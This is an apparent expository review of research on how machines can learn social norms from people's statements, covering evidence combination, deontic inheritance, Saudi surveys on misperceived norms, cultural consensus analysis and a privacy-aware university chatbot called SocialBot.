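The published procedure uses only statements that match the question exactly, and here it finds none. The theory does not define a result for an empty body of evidence, but the natural choice is to leave all support uncommitted. Every status then has a mean of 0.5 and comes out false. The learner makes no mistakes this way, but it can answer only questions that somebody has already addressed in the same terms.

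If the learner treats every rule about shoes as a rule about boots, it gets 0.911 for boots, the same as for shoes. That result is reasonable, but the same method can fail with other evidence. Suppose the only evidence were a reliable islander's remark that people must wear shoes in public. The learner would conclude, with a mean of 0.95, that boots were obligatory in the market. It would conclude the same about sandals, and so would wrongly require the visitor to wear both at once.

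Anyone who must wear shoes can comply by wearing sandals, so Demarcus's order is not evidence either way about whether boots are required. Karli's remark is evidence that they aren't, because boots are shoes, and people who needn't wear shoes needn't wear boots. A learner that makes this distinction uses only Karli's remark and reaches 0.95. Unlike the 0.911, this result does not depend on Demarcus's reliability.

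### Which rules pass to which behaviours

Deontic inheritance is the general form of this reasoning. It rests on a principle that logicians call OB-RM: if doing p always involves doing q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory. For example, on an island where boots were obligatory, shoes would be obligatory too. The principle follows from treating an act as obligatory when it happens in every morally acceptable world. If p happens in all of these worlds, and q happens wherever p does, then q also happens in all of them.

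The rule for prohibitions follows from OB-RM. Suppose that shoes are impermissible.

- That is the same as saying that it is obligatory not to wear shoes.
- Anyone who is not wearing shoes is not wearing boots.
- By OB-RM, it is then obligatory not to wear boots, so boots are impermissible.

Karli's remark needs one more argument. Suppose that shoes are not obligatory. Then boots are not obligatory either, because if they were, OB-RM would make shoes obligatory too. The rest of the table follows by similar reasoning.

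| Status of a behaviour, such as wearing shoes | What follows for a more specific one, such as wearing boots | What follows for a more general one, such as wearing anything on one's feet |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | nothing | obligatory |
| Impermissible | impermissible | nothing |
| Omissible | omissible | nothing |
| Permissible | nothing | permissible |
| Optional | omissible | permissible |
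| Non-optional | nothing | nothing |

A rule carries over only from a broader context to a narrower one, whatever its status, so a rule for public places also applies in the market. In practice, this step is riskier than the one from shoes to boots, because speakers seldom list their exceptions. Karli, for example, may not have been thinking of a market where people gut fish and drop the knives.

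A machine also needs a way to determine that boots are shoes. Olson built a test for another part of the system that would work here. It would open a temporary microtheory, add an imaginary act of wearing boots, and try to prove from stored facts that the act is also one of wearing shoes. The proof succeeds only if somebody has entered the fact that boots are a kind of shoe. The test also takes longer than comparing two names, so Olson keeps it manageable by restricting behaviours and contexts to lists of conditions that must all hold.

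The learner can apply inheritance before or after combining the two statements about shoes. Demarcus's order doesn't bear on boots directly, but it casts some doubt on Karli's remark about shoes, and the conclusion about boots depends on that remark. The learner could therefore combine the statements first. The 0.863 for "omissible" would then carry over to boots, while the 0.041 for "obligatory" would join the uncommitted support, giving a mean of 0.93 instead of 0.95. Combining first is more consistent if the learner assumes, as Dempster's rule requires, that the islanders share a single belief about shoes, since one of the two speakers must then have failed to convey it.

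### Ross's letter

The philosopher Alf Ross objected to inferences of this kind in *Imperatives and Logic* (1941). Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* describes his original argument, which was about commands. Commands are neither true nor false, so it is unclear how one could follow from another. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had proposed describing the situation in which someone has carried out the command, deriving a further description from it by ordinary logic, and turning that back into a command. Ross applied this method to "Post the letter!" Whoever has posted the letter has posted it or burned it, so the method yields "Post the letter or burn it!", which a person could obey by burning the letter.

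OB-RM has the same consequence for obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the paradox of the Good Samaritan. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be the case that Jones helps Smith and that Smith has been robbed. By OB-RM, it ought to be the case that Smith has been robbed.

Logicians disagree about how serious this is. Hansen reports that Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 paper launched modern deontic logic, once called the result about the letter "odd" and later "not in the least paradoxical". A common defence is that the derived sentence is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that John had to post the letter would say merely that he had to post it or burn it.

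In *Alf Ross igen* (2008), the philosopher Sven Danielsson remarks that little remains of von Wright's 1951 logic without the principle. Hansen examines Danielsson's earlier proposal to restrict the principle and finds that the restriction weakens ordinary prohibitions. People who knew that stealing was forbidden could no longer infer that it was forbidden to steal and be a reader of Proust. On the island, a visitor who had heard that shoes were forbidden would still have to ask about boots.

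Ross's example is a smaller problem for a learner than for a logician. Nobody uses "posting or burning" as a category, and a learner that draws inferences only between behaviours people have names for will seldom meet such cases. Obligations that pass to more general behaviours are still a problem. Suppose the islanders require boots at the quarry. It follows that they require shoes there, but a visitor who acted on that conclusion might wear sandals. Hansen discusses a similar case, in which someone must keep the window closed and play the piano. Playing the piano is necessary but not sufficient to meet that demand, and playing it with the window open may even be forbidden. A learner should therefore keep the original statement and not replace it with what follows from it.

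### Beliefs that people do not follow through

Inheritance could be valid for obligations but fail for beliefs about them. Olson therefore leaves it out of the theory of community belief, citing people who condemn harm but accept war.

The example is a good argument against treating inherited beliefs as certain, but a weaker one for ignoring them. Boots are shoes by definition, and hardly any islander will have overlooked that. People who accept war usually know that it causes harm and think the harm is sometimes justified, so they probably never meant "harming people is wrong" to hold without exception. The two inferences have the same logical form, but the one about boots is a much safer guide to what people think.

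A learner could allow for this by giving the inference its own reliability. Let r be the chance that someone who thinks shoes in public are omissible thinks the same of boots in the market. Karli's remark then supports "omissible" for boots with a mass of 0.9 × r, and the plausibility stays at 1. The mean of the two is at least 0.9 if r is at least 8/9. The visitor might well accept an r that high for boots, but few people would accept it for the inference from harm to war.

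Olson's use of inheritance varies. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) relies on it to work out other agents' current norms, and the dissertation develops that calculus for the beliefs of a single person. But individuals also condemn harm and accept war. Inheritance is tolerable in their case because its conclusions are provisional, and the learner drops them when the person says something that conflicts with them. A learner could apparently treat a community's inherited beliefs the same way. Olson says that the two theories will have to be combined, but leaves this for future work.

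### Close evidence and plentiful evidence

Inheritance helps only when one behaviour or context includes the other. Suppose the visitor wants to know about boots in the market, and has heard several islanders say that boots are unnecessary in the library and several others say that clogs are compulsory in the market. The first group mentioned the right behaviour and the second the right context, but neither was talking about boots in the market or anything that includes them.

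Statisticians and philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) adapts a definition from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the feature to be predicted is more common in one class than in the other. Roth and Tolbert's main example is an insurer who wants to know the probability that a customer called Alice will die within a year. No past customer was identical to Alice in every respect, and there are many ways of being similar to her, each of which gives a different death rate.

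They also discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only spectator who is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 if one treats him as a spectator, 0.1 if one treats him as a Scout, and about 0.33 if one treats him as a Canadian. (Taken literally, these numbers settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make 11 payments by 10 people, so somebody is in both groups, and that can only be Alfred.)

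The learner on the island is looking for a belief rather than a frequency, but it faces the same trade-off as the insurer. The statements closest to its question may be too few to support a conclusion, while the more plentiful ones may be about something else.

One response is to retrieve stored cases by similarity. The learner would score each statement for its resemblance to the question and multiply the speaker's reliability by that score. If the visitor put the resemblance between shoes in public and boots in the market at 0.8, Karli's remark would count for 0.72 and Demarcus's for 0.24. The mean for "omissible" would be 0.79, so the learner would draw no conclusion. Demarcus's remark counts again because resemblance works in both directions, even though an obligation to wear shoes doesn't extend to boots. A learner that used similarity would still need the table of inheritance to determine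 which statements to ignore.

Similarity also makes it easy to count the same doubt several times. Suppose four islanders, each with a reliability of 0.9, say that clogs in the market are omissible, and the visitor thinks there is an even chance that the same is true of boots. If the learner halves each reliability to 0.45 and then combines the statements, the belief is 1 − 0.55⁴, or about 0.91, and the mean is 0.95. But either all four statements apply to boots or none do. If the learner combines them first and halves the result once, the belief is 0.5 and the mean is 0.75. Four more remarks about clogs would barely change that figure, which seems right, since they would add no information about boots.

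Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes more tractable when a forecaster has many predictions to make, because this allows a test that a single prediction about one person does not. Two models may both fit the data and still give different predictions for many cases. Those cases form a class, and the forecaster can compare each model's average prediction for that class with the average outcome. At least one model must be noticeably wrong there, and the forecaster can correct it.

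So the visitor could choose between matching rules by asking the islanders questions on which inheritance and similarity give different answers, and seeing which rule does better. But this method requires known outcomes. An insurer eventually finds out whether Alice died, whereas the visitor never observes what an islander believes, only what the islander says next. The less sincere those new statements are, the less reliable the test is. Even a rule that did well over a hundred questions could also be wrong about boots.

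### Whose statements count

The learner must also choose which group to ask about. The selection procedure checks whether each speaker belongs to the group, but not what share of the group has spoken. Karli's remark therefore gives the same mean of 0.95 for Karli alone and for all the islanders. Because Karli is also human, the learner will be equally sure that humanity considers boots in the market omissible, unless someone elsewhere has mentioned the subject.

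Olson's proposed remedy, requiring a statement from every member, would be especially strict here. Demarcus has spoken about shoes, but under inheritance that does not count as a statement about boots, so the learner would have to withhold its answer even for a group of just Karli and Demarcus. Reporting the number of speakers along with the score would be more practical, because the visitor would then know that the 0.95 came from one person.

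In the working system, Olson defines a group as a microtheory that inherits everything stored in its members' microtheories. Someone has linked two people, Karli and Demarcus, to the island's group, so "the islanders" means those two. This avoids speculation about strangers only as long as users remember that the label covers no one else.

Smaller groups raise the reference class problem again, this time about people instead of behaviours. For shoes in public, the mean for "omissible" is 0.95 for Karli alone, while the mean for "obligatory" is 0.65 for Demarcus alone, which is too low for any conclusion. If the visitor meets a second barista, it is unclear whether to expect the islanders' supposed view or to treat Demarcus as the better guide. Roth and Tolbert show what can go wrong with an incident that the historian John Hope Franklin described. Franklin, who was Black, was a member of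 the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, but every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. She had used race as the reference class when clothing would have given her the right answer.

### When a speaker says something new

Suppose Karli later tells the visitor, again in the library, that people must wear shoes in public. The visitor gives this remark a reliability of 0.9 as well. The answer to the original question about shoes now depends on whether the earlier remark still counts.

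| Statements counted | Mean for "obligatory" | Mean for "omissible" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.59 | 0.41 | none |
| The latest from each speaker | 0.965 | 0.035 | obligatory |

If the learner counts every statement, Karli's two remarks cancel out, and Demarcus's remark slightly favours "obligatory". If it counts only each speaker's latest statement, as Olson suggests, Karli and Demarcus agree, which settles the question. That result is better if Karli has changed her mind or corrected a mistake.

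The result is worse if she spoke under pressure. Suppose she made the second remark in the coffee shop, in front of Demarcus's boss, so that its reliability was only 0.3. Counting everything gives "omissible" a mean of 0.86, just under the threshold. Counting only the latest statements gives it 0.25, because the learner discards its best evidence. A gentler rule would reduce the weight of an earlier statement in proportion to the reliability of the later one. The weight of the library remark would then fall from 0.9 to 0.63 after the coffee shop remark, but to 0.09 after a second frank conversation in the library.

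Any such rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the order of the statements should make no difference, because the learner would have reached a different conclusion if Karli had made the same two remarks in the opposite order. However, the requirement covers only evidence that the learner has already evaluated, and one could count discarding outdated statements as part of the evaluation. The learner could then combine the remaining statements in any order. It could also hear the statements in any order, provided it knew when each speaker had made them. But the record of normative testimony has no entry for time, so the learner would need to add one. It would also need to store the original statements, since it could not simply delete Karli's first remark from a running total.

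The learner must also discard outdated statements before it applies inheritance. If it applied inheritance first in the boots example, it would keep Karli's first remark, because "omissible" passes to more specific behaviours, and drop her second, because "obligatory" does not. Only the first remark would be left, so the learner would conclude with a mean of 0.95 that boots are omissible, even though Karli has since contradicted that remark. If it discards the outdated remark first, it has no evidence about boots, and its mean is 0.5.

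## Women's work in Saudi Arabia: when public statements misstate private belief

In every calculation so far, the visitor assigned reliabilities to Karli and Demarcus, and nobody can check those numbers because the island is invented. Research on Saudi men's opinions comes closer to providing a check. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured what the men privately thought about women working outside the home and what they believed other men thought.

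In October 2017 the researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with some college education, to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. The men answered anonymously on their phones, and every other chair faced the back of the room so that neighbours could not read each other's answers. They first said whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. Two national online surveys later repeated the questions.

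| | Riyadh, 2017 | National, 2018 | National, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men surveyed | 500 | about 1,500 | 703 |
| Agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home | 87% | 82% | 84% |
| Average guess about other men | 63% | about 57% | 56% |
| Men who guessed too low | 72% | 92% | 82% |

Bursztyn and colleagues interpret this as pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. On average, the men made a milder error, since they still guessed that a majority agreed. The definition better fits the men in the 2020 survey who rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, since they estimated support at 41% to 44%.

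The men might have told the researchers what they thought educated foreigners wanted to hear. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of the 2018 sample a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. One group read three statements about the labour market and reported only how many they agreed with. The other did the same with a list that added the statement about women's work. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of men who agreed with the added statement. The estimate was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

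### What changed when the men learned the figures

Half of the men in the Riyadh experiment, chosen at random, saw how their group had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. The service was chosen by 32% of the men who saw the answers, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Among men who had not overestimated support, the shares were 34% and 21%.

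Three to five months later, 16% of the informed husbands reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. Their wives were also more likely to have interviewed for a job (6% compared with 1%). Employment outside the home was 9% compared with 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The husbands reported all of these outcomes themselves, and the follow-up was missing about a quarter of the sample.

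A second experiment observed women's own choices instead of relying on husbands' reports. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work interviewing people, either by phone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women told nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls, compared with 33% of those told that 82% of young married men supported women's work.

The information probably worked by changing what people expected others to think. In Riyadh, its effect was the same among men who already supported women's work, so it did not depend on changing opponents' minds.

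### The same question elsewhere

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. They too underestimated support for women's employment, but their answers about its effect on the family showed markedly different patterns. A learner should therefore not infer general approval of working mothers from "women may work outside the home".

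For *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2024), Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues put a similar question to people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll. On average, 91% of a country's population thought women should have the freedom to work outside the home. People in every country underestimated that support, by an average of 21 percentage points. They underestimated men's support by an average of 29 points and women's by 13.

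The results also suggest that people can underestimate support for a view even when its supporters aren't hiding it. Support was 100% in the United States and 99.8% in the Netherlands, where fear of disapproval can hardly have silenced many supporters, yet people in both countries guessed too low. When nearly everyone agrees, almost any wrong guess is an underestimate. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues attribute much of the error to a general tendency to overestimate the minority view and a tendency to exaggerate the differences between men and women.

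A learner also cannot just adjust every guess upwards. The same researchers asked other respondents whether governments and companies should give women priority for leadership positions. People overestimated support for that policy in 20 countries, including Poland, where the average guess was 20 points too high.

### What a listener would conclude

Bursztyn and colleagues did not record what the men said in public, but they found in 2020 that 59% rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Men who discussed it very often underestimated other men's support by only about 4 points on average, compared with 40 points for those who discussed it very rarely. The researchers note that not discussing the subject may cause the error, or that men who think others disapprove may avoid the subject.

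Silence can mislead a learner even if nobody lies. Suppose 87 of 100 men support women's right to work outside the home, but only 10 of them say so, while all 13 opponents state their opposition. If a learner gave each of these 23 speakers a reliability of 0.9 and combined their statements by Dempster's rule, its belief that the men consider such work impermissible would be 0.999.

The group needs care too. The surveys support a conclusion about young married Saudi men, not about Saudis in general, and none of them measured the beliefs of the women whose work was in question. (An earlier poll, the Arab Barometer, found 92% support among Saudi women.)

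### Judging others by oneself

When people do speak, the learner needs to estimate how reliable each statement is. It could compare what they say with what they do, but Olson objects that people can act against their own beliefs, as Demarcus would if he believed in wearing shoes but went barefoot.

The Saudi surveys strongly support that objection. In the 2018 survey, 82% of the men said that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but only 4% had wives who did. A learner that judged sincerity by conduct would conclude that most of these men were lying. But a wife may prefer to stay at home or fail to find a job, and a husband may fear what the neighbours will think.

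Olson instead proposes the "As Reliable as Me" hypothesis, in which hearers estimate from their own experience how often they would state their true beliefs in the speaker's situation, assume that other people are similar, and use that estimate as the speaker's reliability. A visitor who would be honest nine times out of ten in a quiet library gives Karli a reliability of 0.9, and one who would be honest only three times out of ten after a scolding gives Demarcus 0.3.

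This method could help a Saudi man who privately supported women's work but kept quiet about it. He would reason that other men might also be keeping quiet, or saying what was expected of them, and would give little weight to the opposition he heard. The low guesses suggest that many men did not reason this way, or did not take it far enough. However, this is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis that people reason this way, because many of the men may have heard too little about the subject to have any statements to discount.

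As advice to a learner, the hypothesis has a different problem. It compares situations only, so everything said in the same situation gets the same reliability. Social pressure usually pushes in one direction. Suppose that in some public setting all 13 opponents speak their minds, while only 17 of the 87 supporters do and the other 70 pretend to be opponents. (Only the 87 and the 13 come from the Riyadh study.)

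| Public statement | Men who mean it | Men who don't | Share who mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women should be allowed to work outside the home | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Women should not be allowed to | 13 | 70 | 16% |
| Either statement | 30 | 70 | 30% |

A learner that knew exactly how honest people are on average in this setting would give every statement a reliability of 0.3, but it would still reach the wrong conclusion after hearing enough statements. If five men spoke against women's work and one in favour, roughly the proportions in the table, the mean of belief and plausibility for "impermissible" would be 0.85, below the threshold. With ten against and two in favour, the mean would be 0.96, and the learner would conclude that the men consider women's work impermissible, although 87% of them support it.

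The result reverses if the learner assigns different reliabilities to the two kinds of statement. With 0.9 for statements in favour and 0.16 for statements against, the mean for "permissible" from the same twelve speakers is 0.95. The 0.16 is hard to obtain because it depends on how many men support women's work, which is what the learner wants to know. But a learner may know which view people feel pressure to express without knowing how strong the pressure is. It could then at least treat a statement that defies the pressure as better evidence than one that conforms to it.

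The hypothesis also works badly for outsiders, because the hearers who know least about the pressure on local speakers would trust their statements most. A foreign visitor to Riyadh, for example, might have nothing to lose by speaking openly about women's work, and would therefore rate local speakers as highly reliable.

A machine is the extreme case because it has never worked under a boss or worried about its neighbours' opinion, so it has no record of its own honesty to consult. Olson and Forbus call this a cold-start problem because the method needs experience that a new system lacks. They suggest giving artificial agents needs and desires similar to people's, but leave the question open. Building the machine to be honest would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because by this hypothesis a machine that always told the truth would assume that everyone else did too.

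A learner could also start with surveys, asking some people a question in public and others the same question anonymously. It could then estimate from the difference how strongly the setting distorts answers, and in which direction. A list experiment would help where people distrust promises of anonymity. But it shows only what share of a group agrees, so the learner could not use it to find out what any one speaker believes.

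### Estimating reliability from agreement

Anthropologists new to a community face a similar problem because they don't know which informants to trust. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a method that estimates each informant's competence and the correct answers at the same time. A University of Manchester course page on cultural consensus analysis compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the most knowledgeable people.

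For yes-or-no questions, the simplest version of the model makes these assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer for the whole community.
- An informant with competence D knows the answer with probability D, and otherwise guesses by tossing a fair coin.
- Whether one informant knows an answer is independent of whether another does.

Two informants with competences D₁ and D₂ both know an answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they agree. In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. The total rate of agreement is

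D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 removes the agreement due to chance and leaves D₁D₂, the product of the two people's competences. The researcher can therefore calculate this product without knowing any of the correct answers.

Suppose Karli, Demarcus and a librarian answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about the island's rules. Karli and Demarcus give the same answer 81.5% of the time, which corrects to 0.63. The corrected figures are 0.54 for Karli and the librarian, and 0.42 for Demarcus and the librarian. Karli's competence is then

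√(0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42) = √0.81 = 0.9

Dividing 0.63 and 0.54 by 0.9 gives 0.7 for Demarcus and 0.6 for the librarian.

These figures also determine how much each answer counts. An informant with competence D is right with probability (1 + D) / 2, which is 0.95 for Karli, 0.85 for Demarcus and 0.80 for the librarian. If Karli says a behaviour is forbidden and the other two say it is allowed, the answers favour "allowed" by odds of about 22.7 to 19. A learner that started with even odds would give "allowed" a probability of only 54%, despite the two-to-one majority.

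The method avoids the cold start, because a machine can count agreements without social experience. *Culture as Consensus* reports good results from the method with as few as four informants in familiar domains. But each informant must answer many questions, whereas Karli and Demarcus have each made a single remark about shoes. The method also assigns competence to a person rather than a situation, so it would not by itself show that Karli is more candid in the library than in the coffee shop.

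The method fails under shared pressure because it assumes that whatever people agree on is what they know. Suppose that when the Saudi men answer a series of similar questions in public, opponents of women's work always give the conservative answer and each supporter gives it four times out of five, independently on each question.

| Pair of men | Rate of agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
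| Two opponents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An opponent and a supporter | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two supporters | 0.68 | 0.36 |

A competence of 1 for opponents and 0.6 for supporters fits all three corrected figures exactly. The learner would conclude that the conservative answers were correct and that the minority who opposed were the cultural experts. This is right in the sense that the opponents are the best guides to what one is expected to say in public, but they are poor guides to what most of the men believe. The method would fail in the same way if the speakers had all agreed to teach something false.

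A divided group violates the assumption that each question has one correct answer. Suppose Karli and Demarcus always agree, and the librarian agrees with them on exactly half of the questions. The corrected agreements are 1, 0 and 0, so the formula for Karli's competence divides zero by zero.

In larger groups, researchers can look for such divisions with factor analysis. They find the list of competences that best explains the agreements between all pairs of people, then a second list that best explains what is left over. Each list has an eigenvalue, which measures how much it explains. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second, one set of shared answers probably accounts for most of the agreement. If the group consists of two equal camps that agree with each other only by chance, the two eigenvalues are the same. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in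 Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes another way to judge how well the model fits a group.

Dempster's rule has no such test, so cultural consensus theory handles an openly divided island better. But the test can't detect a division that people conceal. In the Saudi example, a single list of competences fits perfectly, and the second eigenvalue would be close to zero. Even where people speak openly, the word "competence" is misleading for moral opinions. A man who sincerely opposes women's work in a community that supports it would get a low competence score, though he knows what he believes.

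### Learning from what people do

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built agents that learn norms without any testimony. The agents collect apples in a simulated world, where some apples are on other agents' land and a river becomes polluted unless someone cleans it. A newcomer assumes that the others share a set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. If an agent passes up apples on a neighbour's land, for example, self-interest would not explain it, so the newcomer becomes more confident that a norm forbids taking them.

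The newcomer updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. In an invented example, an agent would leave such apples alone with probability 0.9 if a norm protected them and 0.1 if none did. Each time the newcomer sees an agent leave the apples alone, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of nine. Three such observations would raise an initial probability of 0.05 to about 0.97.

In the main test, three experienced agents followed five norms while a newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. On average, it found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute some of the false ones to what they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For instance, the cleaners kept the river from becoming very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty and inferred that moving at such times was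 forbidden.

The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers were supposed to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners to do so and often failed. The newcomer's confidence in this norm reached only 0.4, because it could not tell a rule that people find hard to follow from one that does not exist. A farmer could have resolved this uncertainty by stating the rule in one sentence.

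In a case like the Saudi one, a newcomer that assumes norms are shared and sees almost no wives working outside the home might infer a prohibition, comply with it, and so give the next newcomer more evidence for it. Something similar happened when Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated three agents that began with no established norms. The agents tried out possible rules, saw each other complying, and converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. The agents had no private moral opinions, so the simulation does not model pluralistic ignorance, but it shows how a rule can persist merely because everyone takes everyone else's compliance as evidence for it.

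The Riyadh experiment shows why conduct can't replace private answers. Telling men what other men thought raised sign-ups for the job service by 9 percentage points, apparently without changing what most of them thought was right. Conduct depends both on people's own beliefs and on what they think others believe. An earlier version of the 60-country paper, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), reports that actual and perceived support are both associated with female employment. To predict what people will do, a learner therefore needs to know what they think others believe. Olson's four-entry record of a normative belief has no entry for this, so the learner would have to store it separately.

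People's behavior is most informative about their private beliefs when it goes against the apparent norm. In the Riyadh follow-up, every man whose wife had been working outside the home at the time of the experiment had said anonymously that women should be allowed to. If a man's wife did not work outside the home, that did not show he opposed women doing so, because most of these men had also said anonymously that it should be allowed.

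## SocialBot: following one person's changing privacy instructions

A chatbot that takes privacy instructions can receive too much testimony, whereas the Saudi men who kept quiet gave a learner too little. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) imagine a user, Karli, who tells an assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband what prescriptions she takes, and after she has children, she orders it to tell them about her health conditions. Karli means each instruction, but some of them conflict, so the assistant has to work out what she wants now.

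The researchers tested their approach on SocialBot, a chatbot for the members of a university computer science department. SocialBot talks to members through Microsoft Teams, learns which food, drinks and academic topics they like and which events they attend, and passes this on to other members. It does not collect more sensitive preferences, such as political ones. Users can tell it their preferences and what it may reveal, or ask about somebody else.

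### From an instruction to an answer

Olson follows one exchange through the program. Karli says that she likes AI, and SocialBot stores this in the microtheory that models her. She then says that it must share her likes about AI, which produces this record:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Kind of act | revealing something that a person likes |
| Topic | artificial intelligence |
| Owner of the information | Karli |
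| Sender | SocialBot |
| Recipient | left open |
| Context of the norm | none |
| Deontic status | obligatory |

Because Karli named no recipient, the record covers everyone. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot works through a plan for answering:

1. It interprets the sentence as a question from Jan about Karli's preferences.
2. It collects the facts of the current conversation, in case a rule depends on them.
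3. It looks for something that Karli likes, and finds AI.
4. It tries to prove that Karli considers it permissible to reveal this to Jan.

All four steps succeed, so SocialBot tells Jan that Karli likes artificial intelligence. If the third step had failed, it would have replied that it didn't know. If the fourth had failed, it would have replied that it couldn't say.

These two replies can reveal what a user wants to hide. SocialBot looks for the preference before it checks for permission, so a refusal means it has found one. In Olson's sample dialogues, a user called Plato likes juice and forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences. When Socrates asks whether Plato likes juice, SocialBot replies that it can't say. When Socrates asks about pizza, which Plato never mentioned, SocialBot replies that it doesn't know. Anyone who noticed the pattern could take "I can't say" as a yes. Giving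 the same reply in both cases would prevent this.

SocialBot also treats Karli's "you must share" as if it meant "you may share," so it will not seek out people to tell about her interest in AI. In Olson and colleagues' design, the program first chooses an action and then checks whether the norms allow it, so a norm can block an action but cannot prompt one. This hardly matters for a chatbot that only answers questions, but an assistant that Karli had ordered to inform her children about her health would wait until they asked.

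### Comparison with contextual integrity

The entries for owner, sender, recipient and topic resemble those in contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. Kafalı (2017), in *AI for Privacy*, gives the example of physicians, who should not disclose patient information to outsiders but may tell family members in an emergency.

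Nissenbaum describes an information flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the set of terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality. SocialBot's record covers the first four parameters, and divides the type of information into a topic and whether the person likes or dislikes it. The context entry could express a condition such as an emergency, but the record has no entry for what the recipient may do with the information afterwards.

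*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) gives an example in which Karli has allowed an agent to share her medical records but has forbidden it to tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. The agent answers her daughter's questions about Karli's health and refuses to tell her husband whether she takes a certain medicine. The daughter can then tell him what she learned, because Karli had no way to let the agent share information only with people who would keep it secret.

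### Turning sentences into records

Statements of norms have a fairly predictable structure. They contain an evaluation ("you should not"), a behaviour ("eat") and often a context ("in the library"). In Olson's system, a general-purpose parser first translates the sentence into logic, usually with several possible readings. About fifty handwritten rules then search the result for the three parts. Looking for these parts rules out some readings. Olson and Forbus point out that "run" in "You can run in the park" has to mean something a person does, not the flowing of water.

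For "You should not eat in the library", the rules map the negated "ought" to the status impermissible. They set the context to the person being in the library, not to the eating taking place there, because a context must be able to be true before the behaviour begins.

The rules can't settle finer distinctions. For example, the system's knowledge base has separate concepts for eating and having a meal, and both are things that people do. Olson therefore scored such concepts by hand, giving 20 to having a meal and 1 to eating, and the parser picks the concept with the highest score. The choice matters because a ban on having a meal in the library might not cover eating a biscuit.

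Olson tried the system on 105 sentences. Fifty stated norms and came mostly from etiquette books and websites. The other 55, such as "Karli yelled in the library," described similar behaviour without judging it.

| | With hand-set scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of norms recognised | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Recognised statements recorded with the right meaning | 48 of 48 | fewer, number not established |

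With the scores, the system missed two norms, including "You can play songs at concerts." It also mistook two of the 55 descriptions for norms, including "Jack was reading on the airplane." The second column comes from an ablation, a test that removes one component to find out what it contributes. Without the scores, the system caught every norm but chose between similar concepts unpredictably, so Olson could not measure how much accuracy it lost.

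Olson calls all 105 sentences training data and reports no results for a separate set. The figures therefore show that the rules fit these short, simple sentences, but they are weaker evidence of how the rules would handle new ones.

The earlier system by Olson and Forbus, which also recorded how common a behaviour was on a scale from "never" to "continuously", did about as well. It was tested on 235 sentences. It recognised all 100 that stated norms or frequencies and wrongly accepted four of the other 135, some of which came from simplified Wikipedia articles on subjects such as Immanuel Kant and mathematics. But it recorded each behaviour as a single concept, such as eating, while SocialBot has to distinguish telling Socrates about the juices Plato likes from telling Aristotle about them. Olson and Roberto Salas-Damian added 57 specialised rules to handle such sentences.

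Olson also wants the system to complete a record as people add details. Karli, who had banned the plastic spatula for cooking peppers, later says that using it is fine if her son is asleep. Olson adds the sleeping son to the context of the original record, but the record is still marked "impermissible", so it now forbids the spatula exactly when Karli allows it. Storing her second remark as a separate permission would avoid this mistake, as long as the system can work out how the two statements relate.

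### Conclusions that a later statement can cancel

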